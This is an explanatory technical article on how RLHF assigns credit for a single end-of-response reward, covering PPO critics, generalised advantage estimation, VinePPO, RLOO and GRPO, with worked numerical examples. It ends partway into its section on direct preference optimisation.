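# Sparse end-of-response rewards in fine-tuning language models with human feedback, and the use of hindsight relabelling

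## Text generation as a sequence of decisions with one final score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, so that people like its responses better. People compare responses to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learns from their choices to give any response a numerical score. Developers then train the language model to write responses that score highly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the method's roots to economics, philosophy and optimal control. Researchers used it on simulated robots and Atari games before applying it to text.

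A response receives one score, after its last word. It may run to hundreds of tokens (words and pieces of words), and a single score does not show which of them contributed to it. Researchers often call this a problem of "sparse reward", and some have borrowed a remedy from robotics called hindsight relabelling. This method replaces the goal of a past attempt with one that the attempt did achieve. "Sparse" has two meanings that are easy to confuse, and whether the remedy suits language models depends on which one applies.

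### The three stages of RLHF

Two OpenAI projects set the pattern for later work. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained models to summarise Reddit posts. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended the approach to a wide range of instructions and called the resulting models InstructGPT.

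Training begins with supervised fine-tuning, which gives reinforcement learning a sensible starting point. For InstructGPT, about 40 contractors wrote examples of good responses, and the developers trained GPT-3, an existing language model, to imitate these examples on some 13,000 prompts.

Next comes the reward model. The contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each of some 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four contains six pairwise comparisons and a ranking of nine contains 36, so one sitting yields a good deal of data. The reward model reads a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and produces one number, $r(x,y)$. A formula known as the Bradley-Terry model ties these numbers to human choices:

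$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A response that scores one point higher than the other has a 73% chance, and one that scores two points higher has an 88% chance. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so the zero point is arbitrary; Stiennon and colleagues set it so that human-written summaries averaged 0. People's choices are noisy; Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

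The last stage is reinforcement learning. The language model writes responses to another 31,000 prompts, which have no human labels, and the reward model scores them. An algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization) then shifts the language model towards the choices that turned out better than expected. The contractors preferred the responses of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

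### One response, token by token

Reinforcement learning describes a task as a series of decisions. At each step the learner is in some *state* and takes an *action*, which leads to a new state and sometimes a *reward*. The learner's rule for choosing actions is its *policy*, and one complete attempt at the task is an *episode*.

Han and Hu (2026) describe how text fits this scheme in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*. The state is the prompt and every token written so far, and the action is the next token. The policy is the language model, which assigns a probability to each possible token. Each transition appends the chosen token to the text. The episode ends when the model produces a special end marker. The reward is zero at every step before the end marker, where it is the score of the whole response.

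The state must include the whole text because the scheme requires the current state and action to determine what can happen next. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) gives the example of the word "brown", which on its own carries too little of the history. The only randomness in the process comes from sampling tokens. Adding the same token to the same text always produces the same longer text, whereas a block that a robot pushes the same way twice may land in two different places.

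One post in Stiennon and colleagues' dataset is from a 20-year-old man who wants advice for his upcoming first date, at the beach. Suppose a model summarises it as "First date tomorrow. Any tips?", each word and punctuation mark is one token, and the reward model gives the summary a score of 0.62.

| Step | State: the post, followed by | Action | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing yet | First | 0 |
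| 1 | First | date | 0 |
| 2 | First date | tomorrow | 0 |
| 3 | First date tomorrow | . | 0 |
| 4 | First date tomorrow. | Any | 0 |
| 5 | First date tomorrow. Any | tips | 0 |
| 6 | First date tomorrow. Any tips | ? | 0 |
| 7 | First date tomorrow. Any tips? | end marker | 0.62 |

By the Bradley-Terry formula, a score of 0.62 gives this summary a 65% chance of being preferred to a summary of the same post with a score of 0. The score doesn't measure how much each part of the summary contributed. Leaving out the beach may have lowered the score, but an omission can't be traced to any single token.

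(The zeros in the table are a slight simplification. Both OpenAI projects subtract a KL penalty, a cost for moving the model's token probabilities away from those of the model it started from, and Ouyang and colleagues charge it at every token. The human preference still enters only at the end.)

*Credit assignment* is the problem of working out how much each action contributed to a later reward. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) traces the problem to Marvin Minsky, who asked in 1961 how to distribute credit for a success among the many decisions behind it. Two quantities make this question precise. The *value function* $V(s)$ is the reward that the policy will earn on average from state $s$ onward. The *advantage* $A(s,a)$ is the expected reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$, minus $V(s)$. It measures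 how much better the action is than the policy's average behaviour in that state.

For text the advantage takes a simple form. Appending a token leads to exactly one new state, and the reward model pays nothing along the way, so the advantage of every token before the end marker is just the change in value that it brings about:

$$A(s_t, a_t) = V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

If the expected final score is 0.40 after "First date" and 0.48 after "First date tomorrow", then "tomorrow" has an advantage of 0.08. For the end marker, the actual score replaces the next value. When the advantages of all eight actions are added, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the final score minus the value of the bare prompt. If the model's summaries of this post average 0.35, the eight advantages must sum to 0.27. Credit assignment means dividing that 0.27 among the eight actions. The true values are unknown, so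 training has to estimate them from finished responses or do without them.

### Why people judge whole responses

Human scores after every few words could not easily replace the single final score. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) note in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that people find unfinished texts hard to compare and that most preference datasets contain no such comparisons. Even in principle, a fragment has no quality of its own for a reader to score. "First date tomorrow. Any" might continue with "tips?", which is faithful to the post, or with "way out?", which is not. The reader can only guess how it will end, and the guess depends on who will finish it.

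Using the reward model to score incomplete responses instead does not remove the difficulty. Rashid and colleagues proved that a reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry formula on complete responses may give arbitrary scores to incomplete ones. The training objective contains only the scores of complete responses, so two reward models that agree on those fit the data equally well, even if they score incomplete responses differently. For example, a model that gave every complete response its proper score and every incomplete one zero would satisfy this objective perfectly.

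The theorem concerns what training permits, and tests of how real reward models score unfinished responses have given mixed results. *TreeBoN* (2024) tracked scores sentence by sentence on 100 prompts and found them erratic. In one response, one sentence raised the score by 3.70 and another lowered it by 2.66. A poor score midway could still precede a very good one at the end. Partial scores look more reliable on average. *InCo-DPO* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.81 between the score of a response's first 100 tokens and the score of the whole, but some of the responses were shorter than 100 tokens, so their two scores were identical, which inflates the correlation. In *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025), a test on 50 prompts, the correlation rose from 0.51 after the first block of tokens to 0.97 after the third. Some rise is inevitable, since a longer fragment shares more text with the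 finished response.

These results are compatible because a fragment's score can be a fair guide across many responses but a bad one for a particular response, which is where credit assignment needs it. Training on fragments can also give their scores a definite meaning. Rashid and colleagues trained a reward model on fragments, giving each the "preferred" or "rejected" label of the response it came from. They showed that, with unlimited data, the difference between two fragments' scores gives the odds that one fragment's completed response will be preferred to the other's. These scores are therefore closely related to the value function, which also predicts the outcome of an unfinished response.

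### Delayed reward and rare reward

Han and Hu call the end-of-response reward "sparse". Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, describes the same number, the reward model's score, as a "dense" signal for the entire response. "Sparse" here refers to when the reward arrives, and "dense" to how much information it carries. Pignatelli and colleagues complain that the literature often confounds these two properties, and it is better to have separate names for them.

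A *delayed reward* arrives only at the end of an episode, whatever its value. The summary's score of 0.62 is an example, since it came only after eight steps. The score was still informative because a different summary of the same post might have received 0.31 or −0.20, and the model can learn from such differences which summaries to favour.

A *rare reward* is the same for almost every attempt, so the model learns nothing from most attempts. For example, a model might get a hard sum right once in a hundred tries, with a program marking each answer 1 or 0. (A reward computed by an automatic check like this is called a verifiable reward.) In a common training method, the model tries each problem eight times, and each mark is compared with the average of the eight. All eight attempts at this sum fail 92% of the time. Every mark then equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model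 does not change.

Zhu and Han (2026), in *Unlocking the Unsolvable*, found that a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, failed all 64 attempts at 147 of 2,000 competition mathematics problems. After 1,200 steps of training on the full set, it still failed all eight attempts at more than three quarters of the 147. *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes problems that a model fails for many training steps and then suddenly solves. In that study, failed attempts at problems the model would soon solve showed more uncertainty in their opening tokens than failed attempts at problems that stayed unsolved, but both received the same reward.

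The rarity of rewards also depends on the limit on response length, not just on the problem. *MagicBeanStalk* (2026) raised a model's limit from 16K to 64K tokens, and the share of problems that counted as hard for it fell from 33.1% to 10.6%.

A reward model scores only finished responses, so its score is always delayed. It is seldom rare, however, because it can take any value on a continuous scale, and two different responses will hardly ever get exactly the same score. The delay is fairly short by current standards. Zhang puts a typical RLHF response at about 500 tokens, compared with 10,000 to 30,000 or more for hard competition mathematics and over 100,000 for agents that use tools over many turns.

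Scores can differ and still differ too little for training to progress quickly. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied reward models that barely separate the responses a given language model is likely to write. They proved that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the variance of the scores, so a thousandfold smaller variance makes this minimum time ten times longer. Even a reward model that ranks every pair correctly can make training very slow if its scores are nearly equal. The variance also depends on the language model, so a reward model that clearly separates one model's responses may barely separate another's.

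Whether rewards are sparse or delayed affects the choice of remedy. Pignatelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a game in which the player must pick up a key to open a door later and reach a reward. Finding the key and the door for the first time is a matter of exploration, while recognising afterwards that picking up the key led to the reward is credit assignment. With sparse rewards, the learner has few successes to learn from, while with delayed rewards it has many scored attempts but no information about which actions made them good or bad. Pignatelli and colleagues' table of methods lists hindsight experience replay, the robotics technique from which hindsight relabelling of text derives, as a remedy for sparse rewards but not for delayed ones.

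## How PPO carries the final score back to earlier tokens

PPO assigns credit using a value model (also called a critic), a network that predicts the final score from the text so far. When the prediction drops after a token, PPO gives that token some of the blame. Three OpenAI projects developed the standard design for text. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a given style and to summarise articles. Stiennon and colleagues then used much the same design to summarise Reddit posts, as did Ouyang and colleagues to train InstructGPT.

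The design needs four models. The policy writes the responses, and the KL penalty compares it with the reference model, a frozen copy of its starting version. The reward model scores finished responses, while the critic predicts the scores of unfinished ones. Only the policy and the critic change during this stage, and they can differ in size. Ouyang and colleagues paired a critic of 6 billion parameters with policies of up to 175 billion, partly because a larger critic would have had to start from a larger reward model, and larger reward models were unstable in training.

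### The reward at each token

At step $t$ the policy receives

$$r_t = -\beta \log\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)} + \begin{cases} r(x,y) & \text{if } a_t \text{ is the last token}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $\pi(a_t\mid s_t)$ is the probability that the policy gave to the token it chose, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)$ is the probability that the reference model gives to the same token, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The reward model's score $r(x,y)$ enters only once. According to Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), which reproduced Ziegler and colleagues' code, the software computed a reward-model output at all 88 positions of a passage and its continuation, then discarded all but the last.

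Unlike the score, the KL penalty divides exactly among the tokens, because the logarithm of a response's probability is the sum of the logarithms of its tokens' probabilities. Stiennon and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.05. At that setting, choosing a token whose probability has doubled during training lowers the reward by 0.05 × log 2, or about 0.035, and choosing one whose probability has halved raises it by the same amount. The policy mostly samples tokens whose probability training has raised, so the average penalty is never negative. In a 40-token summary whose tokens had all doubled in probability, the penalty would total 1.4 points, enough to cancel a lead in the reward model's score that corresponds to an 80% chance of being preferred.

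Ziegler and colleagues gave several reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy's choices varied, and it stops the policy from drifting towards text unlike the reward model's training data, where its scores mean little. It also keeps continuations coherent and on topic, since the people judging them looked only at style. In some runs they adjusted $\beta$ automatically, raising it whenever the policy had moved further from its starting point than intended.

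The penalty applies at every token, so in a narrow sense the reward is dense. But it contains no information about which responses the contractors preferred, because it is calculated only from the probabilities of two language models. A word that makes a summary accurate and a word that makes it false receive the same penalty if their probabilities have shifted equally. A policy trained on the penalty alone would return to the reference model. That model learned from human demonstrations, so the penalty does keep the policy close to human writing. The critic is still needed to carry the preference score from the last token back to the earlier ones.

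### The clipped objective

Training proceeds in rounds. For each batch of scored responses, the software estimates an advantage for every token, and PPO raises the probability of tokens with positive advantages and lowers that of tokens with negative ones. Fresh responses are expensive, so Stiennon and colleagues went over each batch four times. During those passes the policy changes but the responses do not, so PPO keeps track of how far each token's probability has moved:

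$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that wrote the batch. For each token, PPO maximises

$$\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)$$

where $\hat A_t$ is the estimated advantage and "clip" replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest end of it. Ouyang and colleagues used $\epsilon = 0.2$.

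Suppose a token had a probability of 0.10 when the policy generated it, and its estimated advantage is +0.3. Raising the probability to 0.12 increases the objective, but raising it further does not, because the clipped term stays at 1.2 × 0.3 = 0.36. If the advantage were negative, lowering the probability below 0.08 would not increase the objective further.

The minimum matters when a token's probability has moved the wrong way, which can happen because all tokens share the same network. Suppose other updates have lowered the probability of the token with an advantage of +0.3 to 0.05, half its old value. The unclipped term is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 and the clipped term is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. The minimum is the unclipped term, so the next update can still raise the probability. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), which introduced the method, describes the result as a pessimistic bound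 on the unclipped objective.

Clipping and the KL penalty both restrain the policy, but relative to different models. Clipping compares the policy with the version that generated the current batch, so the policy can still change a great deal over hundreds of batches. The KL penalty always compares it with the reference model. Which tokens get credit depends entirely on $\hat A_t$, not on either constraint, and if this estimate has the wrong sign, PPO changes the token's probability in the wrong direction.

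### Generalised advantage estimation

The estimate comes from a formula that *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015) introduced. It starts with the surprise at each token, known as the temporal-difference error:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

$V$ is now the critic's prediction, not the true value. The discount $\gamma$ can make later rewards count for less, but all three OpenAI projects set it to 1. If we ignore the KL penalty, the surprise at each token is then the change in the predicted score, and at the last token the actual score replaces the next prediction.

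Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) adds up the surprises from a token onward and gives less weight to those further ahead:

$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

The number $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. Stiennon and colleagues used 0.95, a common choice in robotics and games.

An untrained critic may predict zero for every token, as it did at the start of training in Ziegler and colleagues' code, which set the weights of the critic's output layer to zero. Every surprise is then zero except the last, which equals the final score. A token $k$ steps before the last one receives $\lambda^k$ of that score. In a response of 200 tokens with $\lambda = 0.95$, the first token receives $0.95^{199}$, or about 0.00004, of the score. With $\lambda = 1$, it receives the whole score.

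At $\lambda = 0.95$, the share halves about every 13 or 14 tokens, so it depends heavily on the length of the response. Ziegler and colleagues' style continuations were 24 tokens long, so the first token would get 31% of the score. Stiennon and colleagues wanted summaries of under 48 tokens, and the first token of a summary near that limit would get about 9%.

A partly trained critic can give early tokens credit before the final score reaches them. Suppose the expected scores before each of four tokens are 0.5, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the final score is 0.1. The surprises are +0.1, −0.4, 0 and −0.1. The table shows how $\lambda$ turns them into advantages.

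| Token | Expected score before it | Expected score after it | Advantage, λ = 0 | Advantage, λ = 0.95 | Advantage, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | +0.1 | −0.366 | −0.4 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.4 | −0.490 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.095 | −0.1 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.1 (actual score) | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

With $\lambda = 0$, each token's advantage reflects only the change that token made to the predicted score, so the second token gets most of the penalty. With $\lambda = 1$, the advantage is the final score minus the prediction before the token. The first token then gets −0.4, even though it raised the predicted score, because the second token lowered it.

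This is noise that averages out over many responses. Some responses that begin with the same first token continue well and others badly, but if the expected scores are right, that token's advantages at $\lambda = 1$ average +0.1. If the critic's prediction for the opening state is wrong, the error shifts every possible first token's advantage equally, so on average it does not change which of them the policy learns to choose. With $\lambda = 0$ there is much less noise, but any error in the predictions directly affects the advantage. For example, a critic that wrongly expected 0.3 after the first token would change that token's advantage from +0.1 to −0.2 every time. Values of $\lambda$ in between give less noise than $\lambda = 1$ but depend more on the critic.

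The critic learns alongside the policy by reducing the squared difference between its prediction at each token and a target. With $\lambda = 1$, the target is the response's final score. With a smaller $\lambda$, the target blends that score with the critic's predictions for later tokens.

### A biased starting point

Both later OpenAI projects started the critic as a copy of the reward model. The two are similar in that each takes a text and outputs one number. Stiennon and colleagues also gave the critic its own network, whereas Ziegler and colleagues had shared one between critic and policy. Separate networks earned higher rewards in a direct comparison. Stiennon and colleagues attribute this to updates to a shared critic, which can partly destroy what the policy learned before reinforcement learning began.

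However, the copy has a weakness because a reward model's outputs for incomplete responses can be far from the expected final score. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, reproduced the Reddit summarisation project and printed a reward model's output at successive tokens of one summary. The output was −4.87 after the first token, −1.83 after the third-from-last token and 0.65 at the end marker. For every policy and reward model they examined, outputs before the end marker were almost always negative.

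If a critic's initial predictions rise towards the end of the response whatever the text contains, GAE inflates the advantages of the earliest tokens most, because it adds up the weighted increases still to come. For example, suppose the predictions rise by 0.1 at every token only because the response is getting longer. With $\lambda = 0.95$, this inflates the advantage of a token with 100 steps left by about 2.0 and that of a token with five steps left by about 0.45.

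PPO can still work well for short summaries despite this problem, which affects longer responses more. Stiennon and colleagues started their critic from the reward model, and people preferred their 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time.

### Long reasoning

*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) studied models that write a long chain of reasoning before they answer a mathematics problem. The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5 32B on a few dozen examples of the format, then trained it on past problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) and some artificial ones. An automatic check gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The team set the KL penalty to zero, so every token before the last had a reward of zero.

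With standard PPO, responses quickly became shorter and accuracy fell. The reward was based only on the final answer, so it did not obviously favour short responses. Yuan and colleagues therefore examined the advantages and found that they were more inflated for earlier tokens. They attributed this to starting the critic from a reward model. They explain only briefly how inflated early advantages lead to shorter responses, but an intervention supports their explanation. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the critic on responses from a fixed policy, with $\lambda = 1$, until its predictions settled. After this pretraining, response length no longer collapsed.

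Yuan and colleagues compared three lengths of critic pretraining. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, the model solved 20.6% of the AIME test problems with 50 steps of critic pretraining, 30.1% with 100 steps, and 25.1% with 150 steps. They suspect that the longest pretraining made the critic overfit.

Yuan and colleagues also found that, with $\lambda = 0.95$, the final score's direct contribution to the critic's target shrinks with distance from the end of the response, as it does for the advantage. For a token 5,000 steps from the end, the share is about $10^{-111}$, too small for the 32-bit numbers that computers commonly use. The score can still affect earlier predictions indirectly, as predictions near the end improve and then serve as targets for earlier ones, but this takes many updates. They therefore set $\lambda$ to 1 for the critic and kept it just below 1 for the policy.

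They argue that this combination adds no bias to the policy's updates. That is true of the prediction that GAE subtracts for the current state, but when $\lambda$ is below 1, the advantage also includes predictions for later states, and errors in those do affect the policy. The method depends on the better-trained critic keeping these errors small.

| Method | Maximum context | AIME problems solved |
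|---|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 8K tokens | 5.6% |
| GRPO, which has no critic | 8K tokens | 35.8% |
| Critic pretraining, no separate λ | 8K tokens | 29.4% |
| Critic pretraining and separate λ | 8K tokens | 41.9% |
| GRPO | 16K tokens | 38.9% |
| Critic pretraining and separate λ | 16K tokens | 48.8% |

At equal length, the repaired PPO improves the score from 5.6% to 41.9%. The paper's introduction reports a larger rise, from 5.6% to 49.0%, because it compares a run at 8K tokens with one at 16K. The repaired PPO beats GRPO at both lengths.

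It is less clear how much of this gain comes from better targets for the critic. In a separate test, Yuan and colleagues kept the critic's $\lambda$ at 1 and varied the policy's. The model solved 34.3% of the problems with 0.9, 41.3% with 0.95 and 41.9% with 0.99, but only 29.4% with 1. The last figure matches the result without separate settings, so the two runs may have used the same values of $\lambda$. If they did, the experiments show that the policy benefits from a $\lambda$ slightly below 1, but do not test how a $\lambda$ of 0.95 affects a pretrained critic.

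### Telling a good step from a bad one

A critic without an obvious bias may still fail to recognise when one continuation is better than another, which credit assignment requires. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) tested this in *VinePPO*. They trained two models, RhoMath 1.1B and DeepSeekMath 7B, on school and competition mathematics, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. They divided each solution into reasoning steps. After each step, they had the policy finish the solution 256 times and took the share of correct answers as the true value.

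For the 7B model on competition problems, Kazemnejad and colleagues counted a prediction as correct if it fell within 0.05 of this value. The critic's accuracy started low and rose to 65% during training. It often rated hopeless partial solutions as promising, and vice versa. Its errors were also larger later in a solution. They suggest this is because the opening steps resemble the training data, so the critic can rely on memorisation, whereas later steps vary more.

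Then they sampled five possible next steps from the same point and checked whether the critic gave its highest prediction to the best one. A random choice would be right 20% of the time, and for most of training the critic did little better.

Yet by a standard measure, the critic was well trained. Its explained variance, the share of the variation in true values that its predictions account for, was between 0.7 and 0.9. This is probably because most of the variation is between problems, so a critic can explain much of it by telling easy problems from hard ones. Credit assignment, however, depends on the differences between steps in the same solution, and Kazemnejad and colleagues found that most steps barely change the chance of success. High explained variance is therefore weak evidence that PPO is giving credit to the right tokens.

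VinePPO removes the critic and estimates values by sampling. At the end of each reasoning step, the policy generates nine continuations, and their average score is the estimated value of that point. A step's advantage is the value at its end minus the value at its start, and every token in the step receives that advantage. Sampling from earlier points is possible with text because the model can continue from any partial response it is given, whereas most reinforcement-learning environments cannot return to an arbitrary earlier point.

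In one of their examples, the problem gives $f(x) = 2x - 3$ and $g(f(x)) = 5 - 4x$ and asks for $g(4)$. The model calculated $f(4)$ when it should have solved $f(x) = 4$. That step had an advantage of −0.6, and every later step had an advantage of 0 because the solution was already lost. The method has noise of its own, though. In another solution, two routine lines of algebra received advantages of −0.3 and +0.4. With only nine continuations per point, differences of this size can easily arise by chance.

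By the same 0.05 standard, VinePPO's estimates were correct 70–90% of the time. Each estimate averages nine samples, each scored 0 or 1. If the true value is 0.5, the closest possible averages are 0.44 and 0.56, both more than 0.05 away, so the high accuracy must come mostly from points where success is nearly certain or nearly impossible. The task was not hopeless, though, since VinePPO also did far better than the critic at picking the best of five next steps.

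Better value estimates improved training. Kazemnejad and colleagues changed nothing else in their carefully tuned PPO setup, and VinePPO reached higher test accuracy with both models on both datasets. The extra sampling lengthened each training step, from 312 to 583 seconds for the 7B model on competition problems, but VinePPO still matched PPO's best accuracy there in about a third of the steps and two thirds of the time. When the team made the policy's sampling more random, VinePPO learned faster, while PPO broke down at the highest setting. More varied text makes it harder for a critic to estimate values accurately, but estimating them from fresh continuations doesn't depend on earlier training on similar text.

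Kazemnejad and colleagues obtained their best PPO results with $\lambda = 1$, the setting that did worst for Yuan and colleagues. The quality of the critic may explain the difference. Relying on the actual score makes sense when the critic predicts poorly, but a pretrained critic may be accurate enough to reduce the noise. Response lengths also differed, with Kazemnejad and colleagues limiting theirs to 1,024 tokens.

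Both experiments used mathematics problems with answers that a program can check, so their numbers do not transfer directly to training on human preferences, where a reward model's score varies continuously and responses are typically shorter. But the same difficulty applies to any critic that has to detect one token's small effect on a score that arrives much later.

The critic's predictions must still be accurate when $\lambda$ is 1. Each advantage is then the final score minus the critic's prediction, so the advantages of neighbouring tokens differ only if the prediction changes between them. *TPPO* (2026) reports that standard critics fail to track changes from token to token. If the critic predicted the same score at every token, all tokens in a response would get the same advantage, and the critic would not help assign credit among them.

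Researchers are still trying to build better critics. *Start Classifying* (2026) trains the critic with a form of classification instead of the usual squared error, and lists critic pretraining among the refinements that current reasoning systems often add to PPO. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) replaces the usual critic, which outputs only a number, with a generative one that ranked candidate actions more reliably and performed better on unfamiliar data. Accurate critics are difficult and expensive to train, so by then many developers had stopped using critics and switched to methods that give every token in a response the same credit.

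## Treating the whole response as one action

Giving every token the same credit amounts to treating the response as a single choice. The model receives a prompt, picks one response from all those it could write, and gets a score for it. Researchers call a task with one decision a bandit problem, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. Nothing happens between the decision and the reward, so the reward is not delayed.

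In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argue that treating the whole response as one action suits RLHF better than treating each token as an action. Since only complete responses get a score and the text changes only as the model adds tokens, the prompt and the response together determine the score. After pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, the model also puts nearly all the probability on a few of the tens of thousands of tokens it could choose at each step. Earlier researchers had found the simplest training methods too noisy for language, but Ahmadian and colleagues point out that those experiments began with randomly initialized or weak models.

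This argument depends mostly on the language model's strong starting point. We could also treat a robot's whole attempt at a task as one action, but if the robot begins by moving at random, almost every attempt earns a reward of zero. A fine-tuned language model already writes responses of varying quality, and a reward model gives them different scores.

### REINFORCE with a leave-one-out baseline

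The simplest method for a single choice is REINFORCE, which dates from 1992. For a prompt $x$, the policy's average reward is

$$J = \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,R(x,y)$$

where $R(x,y)$ is the reward model's score minus the KL penalty for the whole response. Training needs the gradient of $J$, the direction in which to change the model's parameters. Since $\nabla\pi = \pi\,\nabla\log\pi$,

$$\nabla J = \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,R(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]$$

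The penalty also depends on the policy, but the extra term this adds to the gradient averages to zero. Summing over every possible response is infeasible, but a few sampled responses give an unbiased estimate of the average. Training therefore samples a response, scores it, and makes it more probable in proportion to its score. The logarithm of a response's probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so every token gets the same weight.

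Raw scores make the REINFORCE gradient estimate very noisy. If all responses score about 5, REINFORCE raises the probability of every response it samples, and only slightly more for the better ones. Subtracting a baseline $b$ from the score reduces the noise. It adds no bias as long as $b$ does not depend on the response being scored, because probabilities always sum to 1 and so $\mathbb{E}[b\,\nabla\log\pi] = b\,\nabla\sum_y\pi(y\mid x) = 0$.

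REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) samples $k$ responses to the same prompt and compares each with the average of the others:

$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\neq i} R_j$$

The other responses show how well the policy currently does on this prompt, which is what PPO needs a critic to predict.

### Group-relative advantages

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a close relative, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). GRPO needs no critic, which would typically be about as large as the policy and hard to train from a reward on the last token alone. It keeps PPO's clipping but replaces the estimated advantage with

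$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_k)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_k)}$$

Suppose the model writes four summaries of the post about the first date, and the reward model gives them the scores below. (We ignore the KL penalty here.)

| Summary | Score | Mean of the other three | RLOO advantage | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.62 | 0.19 | +0.43 | +1.04 |
| B | 0.47 | 0.24 | +0.23 | +0.55 |
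| C | 0.31 | 0.30 | +0.01 | +0.03 |
| D | −0.20 | 0.47 | −0.67 | −1.62 |

If summary A is "First date tomorrow. Any tips?", RLOO gives each of its eight actions, including the full stop, an advantage of 0.43. Summary C has a positive score, but the score is average for this group, so it hardly changes the model.

Comparing responses assigns some credit within them. If all four summaries begin with "First date", those two tokens receive all four RLOO advantages, which sum to zero, so they make no net contribution to the update. Only the tokens after the summaries diverge contribute. Among those, a good word and a bad word in the same summary receive equal credit, and only averaging over many summaries can separate them.

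GRPO subtracts the mean of all four scores, which makes every advantage a quarter smaller than in RLOO. This makes little difference, but GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which matters more. If the four scores were ten times closer together, the RLOO advantages would be ten times smaller, while the GRPO advantages would stay the same. This helps when a reward model barely separates the responses, but it also magnifies any noise in the scores.

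### The comparison with PPO

Ahmadian and colleagues trained models on the Reddit summaries and on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues. GPT-4 then compared each model's responses with reference responses from the datasets. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's response.

| Method | Summaries (Pythia 6.9B) | Dialogue (Pythia 6.9B) | Dialogue (Llama 7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
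| RLOO, four samples | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |
| RLOO, two samples | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% |
| REINFORCE, moving-average baseline | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| Token-level policy gradient with a critic | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |

The third and fourth rows are the most relevant to the single-action view. REINFORCE treats the response as one action and has no critic, yet it does at least as well as a method that trains a critic to estimate the value of every partial response. RLOO does better still because it uses a better baseline, which requires generating several responses to each prompt.

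The gap between RLOO and PPO is less reliable evidence, especially the 32 points on Llama. PPO's responses in the dialogue task averaged 16.5 tokens, against 60.6 for RLOO with four samples, so that PPO run may have gone wrong. Ahmadian and colleagues found that the reward rose steadily as they increased PPO's $\lambda$ from 0 to 1. They also found that clipping affected less than 5% of the loss and that removing it did no harm. They argue that a pretrained model's updates are already stable, so PPO's protections against noise add bias and bring little benefit. The study used no human judges and did not test whether the policies had learned to exploit errors in the reward model.

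### Direct preference optimisation

The methods so far still sample responses during training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to train on the human comparisons themselves. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has the same aim as RLHF, a high average score with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$. The policy that achieves this exactly has a known form:

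$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

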